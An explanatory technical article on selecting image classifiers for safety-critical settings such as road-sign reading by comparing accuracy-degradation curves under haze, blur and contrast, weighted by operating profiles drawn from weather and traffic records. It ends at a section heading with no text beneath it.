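# Choosing image classifiers for safety-critical use by how their accuracy falls as viewing conditions worsen

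## Why accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to choosing a classifier

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. A classifier for German speed-limit signs might have seven labels, running from 30 km/h to 120 km/h. Most classifiers today are neural networks. The network takes in the picture as a grid of numbers (three per pixel, for red, green and blue) and computes a score for each label. The label with the highest score is the answer. Engineers train the network by adjusting its internal weights using thousands of pictures that people have labelled.

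Engineers test a trained classifier on labelled pictures held back from training, called the test set, and count how many it gets right. If it gets 970 out of 1,000 right, its accuracy is 97%. Accuracy on unaltered test pictures is called *clean accuracy*, and it is usually the first number people quote about a classifier. An obvious way to choose between several classifiers is to pick the one with the highest clean accuracy.

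A classifier's accuracy is an average over the images in the test set. If most of them were taken on bright days with a clean lens, a score of 97% mainly measures how well the classifier works in those conditions. Two classifiers can both score 97% and still differ widely in accuracy in fog.

### How far apart classifiers can drift

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, trained one small network design in several ways, each time starting from the same 19,610 clear pictures of traffic signs. They tested every version in artificial snow and rain at five levels of severity. At the second level of snow, one version scored 96.6% and another 97.2%, a difference few buyers would act on. At the fifth level, the first had dropped below 70%, while several others still scored about 76%. Scores were lower in the heaviest rain, where the best version scored 70.2% and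 the network with ordinary training scored 57.9%. A version trained with AugMix, a popular method that mixes artificial distortions into the training pictures, scored 29.7%.

The AugMix network's confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy in the heaviest rain. The two differed by 54.6 percentage points on average, and because accuracy was below 30%, most of that difference must be overconfidence. The experiment used 32-by-32-pixel images and a four-layer network, so we should not expect gaps of the same size in a large modern classifier.

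Large classifiers also lose accuracy, by amounts that vary with the classifier and the condition. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two classifiers on photographs of 101 kinds of food. One used DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network from Meta, with a final layer trained for the task. The other used OpenAI's CLIP with no extra training. On clean pictures, the DINOv2 classifier scored 94.1% and the CLIP classifier 92.0%. Artificial frost lowered their scores to 85.0% and 79.3%, widening the gap from 2.1 points to 5.7, while changes of contrast narrowed it to 0.9.

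The DINOv2 classifier stayed ahead under all nine perturbations in that comparison, so choosing by clean accuracy would have worked. A classifier that is much more accurate on clean images will often be more accurate on degraded ones too. However, each of those figures is an average over settings from mild to strong, so the DINOv2 classifier could have fallen behind at the strong settings without the average showing it.

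In other tests, the ranking of classifiers does change when images are corrupted. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) compares two standard networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on medical images under six kinds of corruption, and measures how reliably their predictions stay correct. ResNet-50 had the higher clean accuracy but was not consistently more robust. ResNet-18 scored 90.68% on clean images, but the robustness scores went as low as 62.84% under changes of brightness.

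Classifiers lose accuracy on real photographs too. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested classifiers separately on signs that filled less than 30 by 30 pixels of the original photograph. Every classifier did worse on these small signs than on the full test set. ResNet50's accuracy on them was 87.7%, and a CLIP classifier's was 93.1%.

An engineer probably can't reliably guess which conditions will reduce a classifier's accuracy. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that finds signs with a camera and a laser scanner together, which is a broader task than classifying an image. The system missed 0.72% of signs in fog and 0.52% in clear weather, but only 0.34% in moderate rain and 0.27% in heavy snow. Slower traffic may partly explain this, since according to the same study, slow driving in towns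 and at night gave the system more frames of each sign.

### From one number to a curve

A *natural perturbation* is a change to an image that weather, light, optics or sensors can produce, such as haze, blur or noise. Its *strength*, written ε, ranges from 0 (the unaltered image) to 1 (the strongest setting). Engineers can apply haze to the whole test set at strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and so on, measure accuracy each time, and plot accuracy against strength. This plot is the classifier's *accuracy-degradation curve* for haze. Its left-hand end, at ε = 0, is the clean accuracy. The same classifier has different curves for blur and noise.

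For example, such a graph might plot the accuracy of two classifiers against haze strength. (These numbers are invented.) Classifier A starts at 98% and loses 6 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in strength, while classifier B starts at 94% and loses 4. The two lines meet at strength 0.2, the *crossing point*, where both classifiers score 86%. A is more accurate in thinner haze, and B is more accurate in thicker haze. By strength 0.5, A has fallen to 68% and B to 74%. Real curves bend, and a pair of them may cross twice or never.

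Which classifier is the better buy? The graph alone can't settle it, because the answer depends on how much haze there will be.

One missing piece of information is the *operational design domain* (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work. The term comes from automated driving. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, lists environment, geography and time of day among the restrictions an ODD may contain. ISO 34503 (2023) covers how to specify an ODD for automated road vehicles. If a delivery robot's ODD excludes fog beyond a certain density, the part of the accuracy curve beyond that density is irrelevant to the choice of classifier, provided something actually stops the robot from working in such fog.

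The ODD sets which strengths can occur. The *operating profile* is how often each one occurs, counted per classification. Software engineers have long used the same idea, which they call an operational profile. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a statistical picture of future use, and warns that testers who ignore it are likely to use their testing budget on failures that almost never occur. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the profile to estimate reliability as a probability of misclassification per input. The method divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates how robust the classifier is in each cell, and weights the cells by how often their inputs occur under the profile.

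In the invented example, suppose 90% of classifications happen in clear air and 10% in haze of strength 0.5. Classifier A then averages 95% and B 92%. If half happen in that haze, A averages 83% and B 84%, so B becomes the better choice even though neither classifier has changed.

An accuracy curve still leaves out some effects of a perturbation. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched each clean picture with its perturbed copy across 44 classifiers. The fall in accuracy is the share of pictures that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right, so a drop of 6 points could mean that 6% went wrong and none came right, or that 10% went wrong and 4% came right. Many systems also accept an answer only above some level of confidence. If a perturbation pushes a correct answer below that level, the system rejects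 it, but accuracy still counts it as correct.

### Natural perturbations and adversarial ones

Most research on classifier robustness has studied *adversarial* perturbations rather than conditions such as haze. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels that somebody finds by searching for one that makes the classifier wrong. The altered picture usually looks the same to a person. Haze, by contrast, occurs regardless of whether it causes errors.

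*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines two kinds of robustness in terms of E, the set of all images that a classifier gets wrong. Robustness to a natural perturbation is the probability that a randomly perturbed image falls outside E. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean image has no member of E within some fixed distance of it, so even one misclassified image within that distance counts as a failure.

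The distance is normally an Lp norm, which combines the pixel-by-pixel differences between two images into one number. L1 adds the absolute differences, L2 is straight-line distance, and L∞ takes the largest single difference. L∞ is still in standard use, for example in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which lists classifiers' accuracy against attacks that can change each pixel value by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255. Papers on attacks often call this limit ε, but here ε always means the strength of a natural perturbation. Clean accuracy is a weak guide to this kind of robustness as well. Two of the listed classifiers score 75.3% and 75.0% on clean images, but 38.8% and 53.6% under one of the standard attacks.

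Now try the same yardstick on haze. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model uniform haze by blending every pixel with the colour of the haze:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour

On a scale from 0 to 1, where white haze has value 1, haze of strength 0.2 raises a dark pixel from 0.1 to 0.28. That shift is about 46 steps out of 255, more than eleven times the budget of 4, yet a person can easily read a sign through haze of this strength. A black pixel reaches the budget at a strength of about 0.016, which is almost no haze. A guarantee within that budget may therefore be sound and still cover nothing that a driver would call haze.

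A larger perturbation budget would not help much either. Within that budget, an attacker can change every pixel in whichever direction does the most harm, so a budget large enough to include moderate haze would also include an enormous number of images that no weather could produce. Any classifier would probably fail that test, and engineers would learn nothing from the failure about how it performs in haze.

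Pixel distance generally matches human perception poorly. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a rotation people barely notice can produce a large Lp distance, and that removing a few important edges can change what people see while the distance stays small. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a test on human subjects in which no choice of p fitted their perception. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) therefore start from what people can still recognise, using data from about 2,000 participants, and require that image changes that don't alter people's decisions should not alter the machine's either.

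There is good reason to expect training against attacks to help with random noise, if not necessarily with weather. Ford's group analyzed a linear classifier, one whose right and wrong answers lie on either side of a flat boundary. Suppose it errs on 1% of small pictures (3,072 pixel values each) after random noise has moved them a typical distance of 5.54. It follows from simple geometry that the nearest error is only about 0.23 away from the original picture. Real networks were close to this prediction, so a method that pushes errors further away should also help with noise.

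A good score against adversarial attacks does not show how a classifier's accuracy will fall as viewing conditions worsen. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary adversarial training, in which the network trains on images altered to fool it, can strongly reduce robustness to common corruptions, with fog and low contrast the worst cases. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports average gains across blur, noise, weather and digital artefacts, but every method tried made performance on fog and contrast worse. In the heavy-rain test by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, adversarial training scored 54.0%, slightly below ordinary training.

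### Where the method came from

DeepCert is the work of six researchers at the University of York, Stanford University and Carnegie Mellon University. Benchmarks of artificially corrupted photographs already existed by 2021, the best known being ImageNet-C. Paterson and colleagues had a narrower and more practical aim: to help an engineer choose among several candidate networks for a particular setting. Their tool takes the candidates and a labelled test set, applies a perturbation such as haze, blur or a change of contrast, and finds the strength at which each network starts to misclassify each picture. Combining these strengths across the test set gives curves of each network's accuracy as the perturbation grows. The tool can find the strengths by testing, which is fast but leaves gaps between the tested values, or in some cases by *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that covers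 every strength in a range. It also produces the pictures that the networks misclassify, so that someone who knows the road or runway can judge whether that much haze is likely.

They had in mind both the context that designers envisage before a system exists and the context that the deployed system observes, which may differ. Their own trials used small networks and are now mainly of historical interest, but in them a speed-sign classifier that led on clean pictures lost its lead in thick haze. They also found that tolerance to pixel changes can wrongly suggest which network copes better with haze. For one sign, one network tolerated three times as much pixel change as another (0.006 against 0.002) but failed in thinner haze (strength 0.525 against 0.623).

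DeepCert covers the middle of the job: encoding the perturbations, measuring, proving and comparing. A full selection starts earlier and ends later, and runs in this order:

1. List the conditions in the ODD, and estimate how often each will occur.
2. Encode each condition as a perturbation with a strength from 0 to 1.
3. Measure every candidate's curve for every perturbation on the list.
4. Prove accuracy between the tested strengths, where a gap there could be dangerous.
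5. Check the curves against pictures taken in real fog, rain or darkness, since artificial haze is only a model of haze.
6. Set the minimum that any candidate must meet. In the invented example A wins with an average of 95% while getting almost a third of its hazy pictures wrong, and an average alone would let that through.
7. Choose among the candidates that are left, using the operating profile.
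8. Monitor the deployed system, in case the conditions it meets are not the ones on the list.

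## Listing the conditions the classifier will meet and how often

Both the list of conditions and the estimate of how often each occurs start from a written description of where the classifier will work.

### Writing down the operating environment

ISO 34503 groups the attributes of a road vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) into three categories. Scenery covers fixed features such as road types, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions cover weather (temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall), particulates (such as fog or dust), illumination and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself. An ODD can include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only in combination with another. Its boundaries should be objective, such as "visibility of at least 150 m" rather than "no thick fog", so that people can test whether a given situation falls inside them.

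An invented ODD for a delivery van that reads speed signs might run like this:

- Included: roads with limits up to 50 km/h, rain up to 10 mm per hour, visibility of 150 m or more.
- Excluded: falling snow.
- Conditional: night driving, on lit streets only.

Real ODDs can be much narrower. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) describes one for shunting in a rail yard that covers a single movement, from track 155 to track 112, between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., with a clear sky, clean air and little wind. These limits rule out most weather conditions, so the engineer mainly has to list shadows and the level of daylight.

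The ODD describes the conditions the system is designed for. ISO uses a separate term, the *target operational domain*, for the conditions in the place where people intend to use it, which may well include fog that the ODD excludes. It makes sense to estimate frequencies for the whole target domain first and then separate out the excluded conditions, because their share is how often the system will have to stop or hand over to someone. The operating profile then covers the remaining conditions, with their frequencies rescaled to add up to 100%.

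In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study software that finds the runway in a landing aircraft's camera picture. They point out that engineers can define an operational design domain (ODD) for the whole system (position, speed, weather) or for the images (brightness, contrast), and that the two sets of limits do not always match. A van well inside its weather limits can still get a washed-out picture because the sun is low.

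So each attribute needs translating into what it does to a picture. For a road camera, a first attempt could look like this:

| ODD attribute | Effect on the image | Perturbations to test |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | Streaks, drops on the lens, weaker contrast | Rain, blur, contrast |
| Snowfall | Flakes hide parts of the sign | Snow, occlusion |
| Fog, dust, smoke | Objects fade towards the colour of the air | Haze |
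| Darkness | Dim, grainy picture; long exposures smear movement | Brightness, noise, motion blur |
| Low sun, headlamps | Glare and burnt-out patches | Brightness, contrast |
| Road type and surface | Speed and vibration during the exposure | Motion blur |
| Air temperature | Frost or condensation on the lens | Frost, defocus blur |
| Connectivity | None | None |

### A checklist for what the ODD leaves out

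A list of roads and weather tends to miss camera faults and anything else nobody thought of. *CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, addresses this with the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. A team takes each property of a system and asks what would happen if there were none of it, more of it, less of it, and so on through a fixed set of guide words.

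The team defined the system as the path that information takes from a scene to a computer's answer, and divided it into seven locations: the light sources, the medium that light travels through, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They assigned these locations a total of 52 parameters and applied 17 guide words to each parameter, which makes 884 combinations. Some combinations had no meaning and others had several, and after a year's work the team had 947 entries. In one entry, "less" applied to the exposure setting of the camera's electronics means a shorter exposure than expected, so the sensor captures less light and less detail.

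The team advises writing down the task and its conditions, then striking out any of the 947 entries that can't apply. When six experts did this for stereo vision, which works out distance from a pair of cameras, they struck out 552, couldn't decide on 106 and kept 289. They then looked for the 289 in three well-known test sets. The best, a set of street scenes, contained only 76. Many effects of the medium and the sensor were missing from all three, so an engineer can't assume that a popular test set covers the conditions that matter.

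Six stereo algorithms all made more errors in the parts of images where the experts had marked a hazard than over the images as a whole, by factors of 1.05 to 2.23. These algorithms are at least a decade old and are not classifiers, but the finding supports using the list as a guide to where vision software makes more errors.

Hu and colleagues used the checklist the other way round, to decide which existing image transformations need a safety requirement. Their version has 1,470 entries. The annotated copy, *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, often repeats one meaning in several rows, one for each consequence. For example, "more particles in the medium than expected" fills rows 240 to 243. This repetition probably explains most of the difference between 1,470 and 947. Hu and colleagues dropped entries about the algorithm, because those don't alter the image, and entries about the number of cameras or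 about time, because a change to a single image can't represent them, which left 954 entries.

Next they collected 50 transformations from Albumentations, a software library for altering images, and from the ImageNet-C benchmark. For each one they asked where in the path from light to algorithm it acts, which property it changes and how. Defocus blur, for example, counts as safety-related because it changes the camera's focus, which is entry 1018 in the checklist. Of the 50 transformations, 45 counted as safety-related. They then removed those that can't produce a continuous range of altered images, leaving 31. An accuracy-degradation curve also needs a continuous range, since an effect that is only on or off has no range of strengths to plot. They kept one transformation per checklist entry, which left eight: changes to the red, green and blue values, contrast, defocus blur, brightness,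 frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

Fog is not among the eight. This matters little in a set meant to demonstrate a method (the eight were used in the experiment on human vision), but the list would be a bad one for a van on a foggy coast. An engineer can reuse the tests for safety and for continuous strength, and should then choose conditions by what the ODD contains. Leaving out time also excludes the problem in row 129 of the checklist, where a camera's exposure is out of step with a flickering light and brightness jumps from one picture to the next. Anyone whose classifier reads electronic speed signs should put this back on the list as a change of brightness.

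### Counting classifications, not hours

The checklist doesn't show how often each condition occurs. Weather records measure frequency in hours, but the operating profile measures it in classifications, and a busy hour contains more classifications than a quiet one.

Suppose a road has 88 foggy hours in a year of 8,760. (The example is invented.) Fog then fills 1.0% of hours. But if fog tends to come during the morning rush, and those hours carry 1.5 times the average traffic, they count as 88 × 1.5 = 132 average hours, and 132/8,760 is 1.5% of sign readings. In general:

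share of readings = share of hours × (traffic in those hours ÷ average traffic)

A condition can also account for a smaller share of readings than of hours if it reduces traffic. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Road Weather Management Program* page lists falls of 30% to 44% in freeway traffic during heavy snow. If heavy snow fills 1% of hours, and those hours would otherwise have had average traffic, it accounts for only about 0.6% to 0.7% of readings. The same table has no figure for traffic volume in low visibility, so an engineer needs local counts for fog.

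The profile also depends on what counts as one classification. If a system reads each sign once, the number of classifications rises and falls with the traffic count. If it classifies every video frame, it makes more classifications when vehicles slow down, because each sign stays in view longer. FHWA lists a 10% to 12% drop in average speed in low visibility, which would add roughly 11% to 14% to the number of frames per sign. The engineer can count signs or frames, provided the profile and the accuracy test use the same unit.

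### Where the numbers come from

Airports are a good source, because pilots need to know the visibility and someone has been writing it down for decades. Jensen and Laursen (2020), in *Weather Statistics for Vága Floghavn 2009-2018, Faroe Islands*, tabulate ten years of reports from one airport, 149,400 half-hours in all. Subtracting neighbouring figures in their cumulative tables gives the share of half-hours in each band of visibility:

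| Visibility | Whole year | January–March | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 km or more | 84.83% | 85.13% | 82.43% |
| 3 to 8 km | 10.55% | 11.22% | 11.15% |
| 1.5 to 3 km | 2.44% | 2.36% | 2.79% |
| 800 m to 1.5 km | 0.76% | 0.60% | 0.99% |
| 350 to 800 m | 0.80% | 0.45% | 1.33% |
| 150 to 350 m | 0.57% | 0.21% | 1.23% |
| Under 150 m | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.09% |

These visibility figures provide most of an operating profile for haze. Jensen and Laursen kept the worst report in each half-hour, which suits pilots but somewhat overstates how often visibility is poor. The record covers 85.2% of the half-hours in the decade, and most of the gaps date from before spring 2011, when the airport often reported only once an hour. The figures also don't distinguish fog from snow or heavy rain, which look quite different in camera images. The original airport reports include the weather at the time,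 so an engineer can use them to separate these conditions if needed. Converting visibility in metres to a strength ε also requires the distance to the object, because the same fog hides a sign at 100 m more than one at 20 m.

To weight the bands by traffic, the engineer needs visibility by hour of day, which some weather services publish. Multiplying each hour's figures by that hour's traffic gives the share of readings in each band. The Thai Meteorological Department's *Aerodrome Climatological Table Model B* for Roi Et airport covers 2020 to 2024. In January, visibility below 5 km was fairly common at 7 a.m. local time and absent from the records for 10 a.m., 11 a.m. and noon. The table follows a standard international layout, and the India Meteorological Department prepares summaries for Indian airports in related formats.

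A company that already runs vehicles can use their logs, which record the time and place of each sign reading. The engineer can look up the weather for each reading and count the classifications made in each condition, with no correction for traffic. *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine* (2025) matched every stretch of road to one of 27 weather stations and one of 37 traffic counters, usually the nearest. One traffic counter seemed to report moderate congestion all the time, which is a reason to check the raw data. On a thundery day the weather scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.58 across stations, more than twice the spread in an earlier data set. The nearest station is therefore a less reliable guide to conditions on the road in bad weather, when those conditions matter most.

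Where there is no weather station, weather models can supply the data. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) uses past weather data from the service Open-Meteo to find which conditions existing driving data sets lack, but warns that modelled weather may differ from what the vehicle met.

A pilot camera avoids the matching. The engineer mounts the intended camera on a few vehicles, saves a picture whenever the system would classify something, and sorts the pictures by how degraded they are. The signs don't need labels, because Zhao and colleagues estimate a profile from unlabelled data. The training set can't replace a pilot, because developers usually balance it so that the network learns every category well, regardless of how common each one is on the road. A pilot triggered by a sign detector will save no picture of a sign that the detector missed in fog. That is correct for choosing a classifier,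 which would never receive that sign, but the count will understate how often the vehicle is in fog.

### Seasons, short records and borrowed sites

A pilot at Vága from January to March would have met visibility below 800 m in 0.69% of half-hours, compared with 1.42% over the whole year and 2.64% from July to September. The seasonal pattern is reversed in the Netherlands, where Izett, van de Wiel and colleagues (2019), in *Dutch fog*, found that 75% of the year's fog came in autumn and winter.

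Even a full year of data may not be enough. Izett's group counted an hour as foggy if visibility was below 1 km, and Dutch stations averaged roughly 9% foggy hours in 1958 but 4% in 1959. Very old records are also misleading, since Dutch fog fell by about half between 1955 and 2000. A sensible compromise is to use a long, fairly recent station record to estimate how often fog occurs and a short pilot to measure how that fog affects the pictures.

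Using a record from another site can introduce an error just as large. The Netherlands is small and mostly flat, yet some stations had over twice as much fog as others, a difference of more than 200 hours a year. Two stations only 7 km apart differed by about 10% in most years, probably because one is close to a city. Cities and the sea both tend to reduce fog in the Netherlands. Schiphol, the country's main airport, was among the least foggy places, so a van firm that took its profile from Schiphol would probably underestimate the fog on country roads. Izett and colleagues propose an index, the share of the surrounding area that is city or sea, weighted by how often the wind blows from each direction. It ranked the Dutch stations well by fogginess. An engineer could use it to judge whether a site is likely to be foggier than the nearest station, if both have the same general climate.

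### Fog at night

Conditions often occur together, and listing their frequencies separately doesn't show how often. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1.5% of readings happen in fog and 20% at night. If fog and darkness were unrelated, 0.3% of readings would be in fog at night. But if 60% of the foggy readings are at night, the figure is 0.9%, three times as high.

Weather records show how strongly poor viewing conditions can be linked. At Vága, visibility was below 800 m in 1.42% of half-hours, and the cloud base was below 200 feet in 2.60%. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.04% of half-hours, but they coincided in 0.67%, about 18 times as often. A link is expected because fog is cloud at ground level, but a runway camera still has to cope with both. On the roads, NCDOT, North Carolina's transportation department, found that 49% of fog-related crashes happened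 between 5 and 7 a.m., when for much of the year it is dark or barely light. Crash counts also depend on traffic and driving, so they can be used to identify pairs of conditions to look for, but not to determine how often those pairs occur.

A classifier's curves for haze in daylight and for darkness in clear air don't show how accurate it is when haze and darkness combine. If two conditions occur together often enough to matter, the list should include the combination as a separate perturbation with its own share of the profile.

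### Strengths with no data

The rarest conditions are often the most dangerous, and they have the fewest records. At Vága, visibility is below 150 m in 0.049% of half-hours, or about 73 in ten years. A one-year pilot might record eight or nine of them, perhaps all in one or two spells of fog, or none.

A condition may still occur even if the record contains no instances of it. If a given kind of fog occurred on 0.8% of days, and each day were independent of the last, about one year in twenty would have none (0.992^365 ≈ 0.05). Foggy days tend to come in runs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

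Zhao and colleagues assume that the classifier gets every input wrong in regions they can't examine. This gives a safe estimate of reliability, but it doesn't help engineers choose a classifier because it penalises every candidate equally. Usually only the frequency of a condition is missing, since engineers can measure accuracy by adding artificial haze of any strength to their test pictures. They can then make the choice twice, first assuming that the unseen strength accounts for 0% of readings and then assuming the highest share that the record allows. If the same classifier is best both times, the gap in the record doesn't affect the choice.

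## Giving each perturbation a measurable strength

Weather records give fog as visibility in metres, but a test with artificial haze needs a strength ε. For each perturbation, the engineer needs a formula that alters an image by a chosen strength and a way to match that strength to real conditions on the road.

### Haze, contrast and blur

DeepCert has formulas for three perturbations. In each formula, x is a pixel's original value in one of its three colours, from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), and x′ is the new value.

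The haze formula, with C for the haze colour, is:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

White haze (C = 1) of strength 0.5 turns a pixel of 0.2 into 0.6 and a pixel of 0.8 into 0.9, which shrinks the difference between them from 0.6 to 0.3. Haze of strength ε multiplies every difference between pixels by 1 − ε, so at strength 1 every picture becomes the same solid colour. A classifier then gives every picture the same label, and its accuracy equals that label's share of the test set. In the speed-sign trial by Paterson and colleagues, the two most accurate networks both chose the same speed limit for the solid-colour picture, and each of the seven labels made up between 11% and 18% of the test set.

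The contrast formula is:

x′ = (x − 0.5ε) / (1 − ε), with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1

At strength 0.4, a pixel of 0.8 becomes (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1, and a pixel of 0.2 becomes 0. Pixels darker than 0.2 also turn black and pixels lighter than 0.8 turn white, so detail in the shadows and highlights disappears.

This formula increases contrast, although Paterson and colleagues introduce it as a model of scenes whose range of brightness is too wide for the camera, where contrast "may become compressed". In the published code for DeepCert, Contextual Robustness' *Source code for contextual_robustness.transforms*, the function is called "increase_contrast". The formula is a reasonable model of the overexposed patches that low sun causes, but not of the weak contrast of a wet, grey day.

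Solving DeepCert's contrast formula for x gives x = (1 − ε)x′ + 0.5ε, which is the haze formula with mid-grey (C = 0.5) as the haze colour. Apart from the clipping at 0 and 1, DeepCert's contrast change therefore reverses grey haze. An engineer who wants weaker contrast can apply this haze instead. At strength 0.4, it turns pixels of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.68 and 0.32.

The contrast formula divides by zero at strength 1, so the code uses 0.99999 instead. In an ordinary image, this pushes every colour value to either 0 or 1, leaving at most eight colours.

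Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights add up to 1 and follow a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on the pixel. Suppose a black (0) line one pixel wide crosses a white (1) background, and the weights across the line are ¼, ½ and ¼. A pixel on the line becomes ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5, and a pixel beside it becomes ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = 0.75. The line is now wider and paler, and a wider bell curve would make it paler still.

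Paterson and colleagues define ε for blur as proportional to the standard deviation of the bell curve. The published code does something different. Its default settings use a square of 17 by 17 pixels and a standard deviation of 8.5 / (20 − 19.99ε) pixels, which works out like this:

| Strength ε | Standard deviation | Value of a one-pixel black line on white |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 pixels | 0.24 |
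| 0.5 | 0.85 pixels | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 4.2 pixels | 0.90 |

The code blurs the picture slightly even at strength 0, which should mean no change. The blur only doubles between 0 and 0.5, then grows fivefold between 0.5 and 0.9. An accuracy curve measured with this code will tend to look flat over much of the scale and then drop, partly because the blur grows so unevenly. An engineer starting from scratch could multiply ε by the widest blur expected in use, which gives no blur at 0 and even steps after that.

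A width in pixels also means little without the size of the object. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested software that finds people in drone pictures, and scaled motion blur to the frame size. At the strongest setting, the blur was 100 pixels long in one set of pictures and 16 in the other, although most people in both sets were in the same range of pixel sizes. For road signs, it would make more sense to state the blur as a fraction of the sign's width.

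### From metres of visibility to ε

Fog scatters some of a sign's light away from the camera and scatters daylight, called airlight, towards it. In uniform fog, the fraction of the sign's light that reaches a camera d metres away is t = exp(−βd), where β describes how dense the fog is. The camera receives t × sign + (1 − t) × airlight, which is the haze formula with ε = 1 − t and airlight as the haze colour. This formula follows from Koschmieder's law of 1924, by which an object's contrast against the horizon sky falls by the factor exp(−βd).

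The next step is to get β from a visibility report. Meteorologists now measure visibility as the meteorological optical range. WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's guide to weather measurement, defines this as the length of air that reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. A black object at that distance keeps 5% of its contrast against the horizon. If V is the visibility, then exp(−βV) = 0.05, so β = ln(20) / V, which is very nearly 3/V. This gives:

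ε = 1 − exp(−3d/V)

| Visibility V | Sign at 20 m | Sign at 50 m | Sign at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 300 m | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 150 m | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 100 m | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

How hazy a sign looks depends only on the ratio of its distance to the visibility. A sign 100 m away in 300 m visibility looks exactly as hazy as one 50 m away in 150 m visibility.

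The formula turns a visibility record into an operating profile for haze. At Vága airport, visibility was 1.5 km or more in 97.8% of half-hours, which means a haze strength below 0.10 for a sign 50 m away. The remaining 2.2% cover almost the whole scale. If a classifier is tested at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, nearly all of the airport's weather falls between the first two points, so a few extra strengths below 0.1 would be worth adding.

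The profile must also account for the distances at which the system reads signs. If a van classifies every frame as it approaches a sign from 100 m to 20 m away in 150 m visibility, ε falls from 0.86 to 0.33. A system that classifies signs only at close range will have a much milder profile in the same fog.

Strength can also be converted back to visibility, using V = 3d / −ln(1 − ε). In the invented example with classifiers A and B, the curves crossed at strength 0.2, which corresponds to a visibility of about 670 m for signs 50 m away and about 270 m for signs 20 m away. Someone who knows the road can judge how often it gets that foggy, but would find it hard to judge how often the strength reaches 0.2.

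Some visibility figures use a contrast threshold other than 5%. Koschmieder proposed 2% as the lowest contrast people can see, and WMO notes that others have proposed values from 0.77% to 20%. IALA's *Meteorological Visibility*, a dictionary entry from the international body for marine aids to navigation, gives 5% for practical observation and 2% for ideal laboratory conditions. With 2%, the 3 in the formula becomes 3.9, and the strength for a sign 50 m away in 300 m visibility rises from 0.39 to 0.48. Modern sensors measure the 5% range, according to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*, and their readings are usually close to what an observer would judge by eye. Airports may also report runway visual range, which can't be used directly in the formula because it depends on the brightness of the runway lights and the background.

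The formula assumes that fog and daylight are uniform from the sign to the camera, which isn't true of patchy fog. It also assumes that the reduced visibility is due to fog droplets. WMO advises more care with visibility readings when rain, snow or blowing sand is the cause.

DeepCert's haze uses a single ε for the whole picture, as if everything in it were equally far away. That is fine for a picture cropped tightly around a sign. In a wider picture, haze with a strength of 0.39 for a sign at 50 m has a strength of 0.86 for a hillside at 200 m, so the background fades much more than the sign. If the distance to each pixel is known, the engineer can give each pixel its own strength.

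The assumption most likely to cause trouble is that pixel values are proportional to the amount of light. The law describes amounts of light, but an ordinary image file stores roughly that amount raised to the power 1/2.2 (gamma encoding). If a sign is 50 m away in white haze with 300 m visibility, the camera receives 0.39 of full brightness from a black pixel on it, and the file stores 0.39^(1/2.2) = 0.65. The DeepCert code has no decoding step, so on ordinary image files it would turn the same pixel into 0.39. A white pixel is 1 either way, so the black-to-white difference in the file is 0.35 when gamma encoding is accounted for and 0.61 when it is ignored.

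Haze blended directly into stored pixel values is thinner than the fog it is supposed to match. If an engineer measures accuracy curves this way and converts visibility with the formula above, every candidate will probably look too good in fog, and the comparison will be biased towards whichever is best in thin haze. The engineer can correct this by decoding the picture (raising each value to the power 2.2), adding the haze, and encoding it again. Cameras use slightly different encodings, so the right one is that of the camera the system will use.

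The same applies to darkness, because halving the light multiplies the stored pixel value by about 0.73, not 0.5. Vinaykumar and Kamasani decode their pictures before dimming them, and state the dimming in stops, each of which halves the light. Even when these steps are done properly, the accuracy curves still need to be checked against pictures of real fog.

### Measuring what is left to see

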